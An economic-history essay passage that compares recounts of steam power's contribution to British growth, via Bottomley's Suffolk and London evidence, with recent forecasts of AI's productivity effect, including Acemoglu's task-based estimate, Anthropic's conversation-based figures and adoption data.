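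If Bottomley's national figure is right, the estimate of horsepower in use, which Crafts used instead of capacity, rises from 1.67 million to 2.44 million. Scaling up Crafts's saving of 1.2 per cent of GDP for 1850–70 in proportion gives about 1.75 per cent, though this is only an illustration and Bottomley did not make the calculation. If the capital-deepening part grows in the same proportion, the contribution of stationary engines rises from 0.12 points a year to about 0.18, and that of all steam from 0.41 to about 0.47. Steam would then be more important than Crafts thought, but a reader who found his figure modest would probably find this one modest too.

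The recount does little to move steam's influence back into the classic Industrial Revolution. Suffolk had only 16 documented engines in 1837. The total power of the county's engines then doubled every six or seven years until 1870, as better coastal shipping made coal cheaper. This growth began after 1830 but before high-pressure engines were common, so Bottomley suspects that Crafts was wrong to argue that steam's wider adoption depended on them.

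### Work that only steam could do

Bottomley's other objection is that much of the work engines did had no substitute at any price.

Bottomley's largest example is London's sewage. From 1875, four pumping stations with a combined 2,528 horsepower lifted it out of the city. A better-than-average waterwheel of the time produced 40 horsepower, and the most powerful in the world about 280. Replacing the engines would have taken more than sixty 40-horsepower wheels along the sewers, on small tributaries of the Thames where he doubts that even one suitable site existed. The companies that supplied London's drinking water used another 10,566 horsepower.

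Small towns had the same difficulty. In 1858 the commissioners of Bury St Edmunds, a Suffolk market town, asked for advice on supplying it with water. They were told that raising the water by water power was "utterly impossible" because the river did not fall steeply enough. The steam engine they installed the next year produced only about 8 horsepower. Horses might have done that work, at least on a smaller scale, and the town had considered them in 1851. But pumping away the sewage took about 20 horsepower, and engineers elsewhere had failed to make more than 16 horses work together to lift water.

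In Ipswich it was difficult to get enough power in one place without steam. The town's three tidal mills had used up its water power by 1800. Its 17 windmills could together produce 116 horsepower in 1841, but only when the wind blew. Five years later a single steam-driven flour mill had about 128. By 1870 the engineering firm Ransomes had 500 horsepower at its works, next to a fertilizer plant with 193. Neighbouring works could run steam engines without reducing each other's power, whereas a mill that dammed a river left less water power for others nearby.

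These cases are a problem for von Tunzelmann's method because it needs the price of a substitute for steam, and where there was no substitute, the savings cannot be calculated. Consumer surplus would be the right measure of the loss, but estimating it requires knowing what people would have paid for clean water, or how much less a manufacturer would have made elsewhere.

Crafts avoided this difficulty only by asking a narrower question. He compared engines with older engines, so he did not have to assume that water could replace them, but he also put no value on what steam made possible in the first place. In his calculation for 1870–1910, an 8-horsepower engine like the one at Bury saves about £31 a year, or £3.9 per horsepower, whether it supplies a town with water or only makes a miller's work more convenient. Bottomley cites an estimate that spending on sanitation accounts for up to 60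 per cent of the fall in urban death rates in England between 1861 and 1900. Most of the value of those longer lives would not appear in GDP.

The lack of substitutes is therefore a deeper objection than the recount, but it is harder to quantify. Bottomley does not estimate what share of Britain's engines did irreplaceable work or offer a new figure for steam's contribution to growth. Some of the work could also have moved. A manufacturer who could not find power in Ipswich might have built beside a river elsewhere, at a cost that a better calculation could in principle include, but London's sewage had to be pumped in London. Bottomley's evidence on substitutes comes mostly from the decades after 1840, and Suffolk had no steam engines in 1800.

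## Using the steam estimates to predict AI's effect

Writers who use steam as a guide to AI mostly rely on Crafts, not von Tunzelmann. The Economist's column *The AI boom* (2023) uses Crafts's finding that steam's contribution to British productivity growth peaked after 1850. *A New Industrial Revolution?* (Kishtainy 2025), in the International Monetary Fund's magazine, cites Crafts for the view that steam's impact was "slower and smaller than previously believed". The economist Brad DeLong, in *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology* (the initials stand for modern advanced machine-learning models), leans more on Paul David's history of electric motors. An opinion article in the Gulf Times credits unnamed economic historians, and none of the four pieces mentions von Tunzelmann.

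### Small effects and late effects

These writers use steam to support two claims that are easy to confuse. One is that a famous technology may add little to national income in total. The other is that it may add a great deal, but decades after it appears. Weak productivity figures in 2026 are a fair sample of what is to come if AI's total effect will be small, but almost no guide to it if the effect is merely late.

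Crafts's work on steam partly supports both claims, since he found that stationary engines had a modest effect and that steam as a whole had a late one. *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology* (Crafts 2021) stresses the delay. It concludes that steam, electricity and computing all had big effects on productivity, but with a lag, which was substantial for steam and electricity. Crafts argues that the Industrial Revolution mattered less for its short-run growth than for the "invention of a new method of invention", which raised the rate of technological progress in the long run. Although sceptics quote his figures, he was fairly hopeful about AI, which he thought could be the basis of a fourth industrial revolution because it may make research itself more productive.

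The Economist and Kishtainy also mainly argue that the gains from a new technology are delayed. The Economist blames steam's delay on wasteful early engines and a shortage of capital. It also cites the "productivity J-curve", the idea that measured productivity can dip at first while businesses spend time learning to use a new technology. Kishtainy expects AI's gains to come sooner than steam's, as computing's did, but doubts that growth will be spectacular. DeLong comes closest to claiming that the effect will be small. He expects current AI to add perhaps 1 per cent to American GDP over a decade and calls anything more transformative speculative. The Gulf Times article accepts that the measured gains from steam and electricity were "surprisingly modest", but calls it absurd to conclude that these technologies did not transform the economy.

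In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) explain why some technologies raise productivity growth for longer than others. The light bulb raised growth only while people were installing it. The electric dynamo kept leading to new products and factory layouts, so its effect lasted longer. The compound microscope made research more efficient, which can raise growth for longer still. They find that generative AI has the features of both the dynamo and the microscope, but warn that growth will rise only if AI's contribution exceeds the fading contribution of earlier computing.

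Steam may be the wrong comparison if AI comes to do most human work. Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, argues that general-purpose technologies usually change economies very gradually, but that an AI able to replace human labour in most fields would be more like the whole Industrial Revolution, or the beginning of farming. Kishtainy is doubtful. He cites the economist William Nordhaus's tests for whether such a change is near. Most are far from being met because so much of the economy is physical.

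### Acemoglu's forecast

The best-known low forecast for AI uses arithmetic very like von Tunzelmann's. The economist Daron Acemoglu (2024), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, set out to check predictions such as one by Goldman Sachs that AI would add 1.5 percentage points a year to American productivity growth for a decade. He divides all production into tasks and applies a result called Hulten's theorem:

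TFP gain = share of GDP in the tasks that AI affects × average cost saving on those tasks

To estimate the share of tasks affected, Daron Acemoglu started from a study of which jobs AI could help with. Weighted by wages, the exposed tasks make up 20 per cent of American work. Based on a study of computer vision, software that interprets images, he estimated that AI would be worth its cost in only 23 per cent of those tasks, or 4.6 per cent of all work. To estimate the saving, he averaged the results of two 2023 studies, one of people doing writing tasks and one of customer-service staff, and got 27 per cent of labour costs. Labour is only part of the cost of production, so the saving on the total cost of the affected tasks is 14.4 per cent.

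0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144 = 0.0066, or 0.66 per cent over ten years

Acemoglu thinks even this is probably too high, because those studies looked at tasks that are easy for AI to learn. He estimates that at most 73 per cent of the exposed tasks are easy and assumes the savings on the rest are a quarter as large, which cuts the total to 0.53 per cent. If he includes the bigger gains that another study found in programming, or further falls in the cost of chips, the total rises to about 0.9 per cent. With the extra investment that AI would encourage, his main estimate implies that GDP rises by 0.93 to 1.16 per cent. That is roughly 0.1 percentage points a year, close to the 0.12 that Crafts found for stationary steam engines in 1850–70.

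Acemoglu's estimate differs from a social saving in two ways. First, Von Tunzelmann and Crafts measured past savings, whereas Acemoglu forecasts future ones from studies of the first chatbots. Second, a social saving multiplies the fall in cost by the quantity that people buy after the change, while Acemoglu multiplies it by the share of the economy that the tasks had before. In the earlier example, a good's price falls from $10 to $8 and its sales rise from 600,000 to a million. Multiplying the $2 fall by the initial quantity gives a gain of $1.2 million, and multiplying it by the final quantity gives $2 million. The true gain, $1.6 million, is between the two.

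Initial weights therefore give a floor and final weights a ceiling. The gap between them hardly matters for the small changes that Hulten's theorem assumes, but it was very large for steam. Between 1830 and 1870 the yearly cost of one steam horsepower in a Lancashire mill fell by £12.4. That saving is worth about £2 million a year when multiplied by Britain's steam horsepower in 1830, and about £25.5 million when multiplied by the horsepower of 1870, though some of the extra horsepower came from general economic growth rather than cheaper steam. The gap should be narrower for AI, because Acemoglu starts from all the work that AI could affect, not just the little it was already doing. But his claim that 0.66 per cent is an upper bound depends on his inputs, because the formula itself tends to underestimate the effect.

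Acemoglu also sets aside improvements to tasks that machines already do, and leaves new kinds of work out of his main figure. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an online critique, attacks his estimate for these omissions. Acemoglu accepts that new tasks could raise productivity much more, but points out that some, such as making deepfakes, do harm. In one very speculative calculation, AI raises GDP by 2 per cent while making people worse off by the equivalent of 0.72 per cent of their consumption.

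### Changing the inputs

Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) reaches a far higher figure. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had Claude estimate how long the tasks in 100,000 conversations would take with and without its help. By these estimates, the average task would have taken about 90 minutes unaided, and Claude cut the time by about 80 per cent. Extrapolated to the American economy, this would add 1.8 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth for a decade, or almost 20 per cent in all.

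Two months later, Anthropic (2026) adjusted its estimate for the tasks Claude fails at. The estimate fell to 1.2 points a year for people using the Claude website and app, and to 1.0 for businesses using the programming interface, which give it a harder mix of tasks. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* explains that complex tasks offer the largest time savings, but Claude fails at them more often. Even the lower figures are about ten times Acemoglu's. They fall between the 0.68 points a year that Crafts reported for computing in 1974–90 and the 1.79 for the late 1990s.

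Anthropic's sample is biased, because people bring Claude the tasks they expect it to help with. The conversations also don't show how long users spent checking the answers. But Anthropic's figure for time saved is useful for testing how much Acemoglu's result depends on each of his inputs. The table reapplies his formula. Its fourth row replaces his 27 per cent labour saving with Anthropic's 80 per cent, which makes the overall cost saving about 43 per cent.

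| | Tasks exposed | Share worth doing with AI | Cost saving | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's main estimate | 20% | 23% | 14.4% | 0.66% |
| Twice as many exposed tasks | 40% | 23% | 14.4% | 1.3% |
| AI worth using for every exposed task | 20% | 100% | 14.4% | 2.9% |
| Anthropic's time saving | 20% | 23% | 43% | 2.0% |
| AI worth using everywhere, with Anthropic's time saving | 20% | 100% | 43% | 8.5% |
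| All three changes | 40% | 100% | 43% | 17% |

No single change raises the total above 3 per cent. A large effect needs several changes at once, which is more plausible than it sounds because a more capable and cheaper AI would raise all three inputs together. The 23 per cent has the most room to rise and probably the weakest evidence, since it comes from image recognition and not from the language models that most businesses now use. It also depends directly on what AI costs.

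### Cost and speed of improvement

The yearly cost of a horsepower of steam took 110 years, from 1800 to 1910, to fall fivefold. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a paper by Federal Reserve staff (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), cites an estimate that better algorithms alone make AI models three times more efficient every year. At that rate, a fivefold gain takes about eighteen months. AI models are also becoming able to finish longer programming jobs, whereas better steam engines mostly did the same work with less coal.

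A sceptic can answer that computing also became cheaper very quickly without transforming growth for long. As an input gets cheaper, it usually becomes a smaller part of total cost, so further price cuts save less. Carollo and colleagues also concede that it is hard to infer productivity at work from what models can do in tests. Still, steam is least useful as a precedent here, because much of its delay came from decades of waiting for engines and boilers that were cheap to run, and AI users have had no such wait.

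### Adoption

A quarter of American business establishments use AI four years after ChatGPT appeared, according to Census Bureau figures reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The share is above 60 per cent among computing and publishing firms. Overall adoption is 2.3 percentage points higher than businesses predicted six months earlier. By comparison, steam engines supplied about a fifth of Britain's power in 1800, nearly ninety years after Newcomen's first engines.

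The two measures differ, however, because horsepower records the work the engines did, while a business counts as an AI user even if it uses very little. Carollo and colleagues find that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. The Census Bureau also widened its question in November 2025 to cover AI in any business function, so the current figure can't be compared with earlier ones. Growth in AI use has slowed among businesses with fewer than ten employees, and only 28.2 per cent of all establishments expect to use AI six months from now.

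Investors are moving faster than users. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* (2026) describes a projection that spending on data centres, chips and power will total $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032. That averages 3.63 per cent of American GDP a year, a larger share than in the railroad boom. Railways were the part of steam that raised British growth quickly, and investors also built them quickly. But a social saving counts this spending as a cost, and the benefit is whatever the data centres later save their users.

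### From tasks to final output

Faster work on one task helps the economy only if more, better or cheaper products come out at the end. In programming, where AI has spread furthest, much of the gain does not reach the finished product. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) reports a study by the economists Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and that downloads did not rise to match.

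In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) compared firms that adopted AI tools earlier with those that adopted them later, using records of 300 million work events at 718 firms, including code changes and calendar entries. Both coding assistants and the more independent AI agents made programmers more productive. With agents, however, colleagues took longer to review the code, left more comments and sent a larger share back for revision. Acemoglu's formula would count the time saved on writing code without subtracting the extra time spent checking it.

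National figures show little effect from AI so far. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate that data-centre construction has raised American GDP by about 0.3 per cent, or 0.6 per cent with the accompanying stock market boom. The effect is small because three quarters of the extra investment went on imports. These percentages measure the demand that the spending created, not social savings, and would be much the same if the data centres turned out to be useless. Furman left out productivity gains. He sees signs of them, but calls them "debatable and not large".

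In July, Furman roughly estimated that AI may have added about half a percentage point in total to American productivity since 2019 (quoted in Feng 2026, *AI真的提高了生产力了吗*, "Has AI really raised productivity?"). If so, AI has already produced around half the rise in GDP that Acemoglu's main estimate predicts over a decade. Furman expects productivity growth to rise from 1.5 to about 2.5 per cent a year, not to the 10 per cent that some in Silicon Valley hope for. In the same article, the economist Ilian Mihov disputes even the half point. He calculates that the productivity growth of 2024 and 2025 did not come from TFP, and that TFP fell in 2026.

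Optimists read the same period as the upward part of the J-curve. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports the view that businesses entered a "harvest phase" in 2025, when productivity growth doubled. Human Resources Director's *AI's productivity payoff is real but narrow* (2026) finds that output per worker is rising fast in a few industries that use AI heavily, while their payrolls shrink. Carollo and colleagues think the national pickup in productivity growth began too early for generative AI to explain much of it, though they expect large and lasting effects later. On balance, the evidence favours Furman's cautious reading that AI has brought real gains in some places but its total effect is still hard to distinguish from zero.

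GDP may not include some of AI's benefit. DeLong imagines Amazon adding an AI model and the computers to run it, while selling the same products as before. Measured productivity falls because the company uses more resources for the same sales, but shopping becomes easier. That gain is consumer surplus, which GDP does not record.

### Research and other work without a substitute

The use of AI in scientific research is the closest parallel to Bottomley's irreplaceable steam engines. Acemoglu left it out of his estimate because he thought AI was unlikely to produce large-scale scientific advances within ten years.

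That assumption already looks too cautious. According to Carollo and colleagues, AI tools appear to be speeding up research and development directly. Their examples include protein research and the recent apparent resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. No one could have bought that answer from human researchers at a known price, so its social saving would be as hard to calculate as that of London's sewage pumps.

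In other research, people could do the work instead of AI. Carollo and colleagues also give the example of AI researchers who use AI coding tools to speed up their own work. An economist could in principle work out what it would have cost to pay people to write the same code. But cheaper AI research also leads to better and cheaper AI, which raises every input in Acemoglu's formula, and a one-year comparison of costs doesn't account for that.

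A sceptic would reply that a discovery, such as an answer to a question about the equations of fluid flow, does not by itself make anything cheaper to produce. New drugs and materials still need laboratories, trials and factories, and these may become a bottleneck, as code review is in programming. Acemoglu may therefore be right about GDP in the decade he was forecasting even if he was wrong about how soon AI would contribute to major research.
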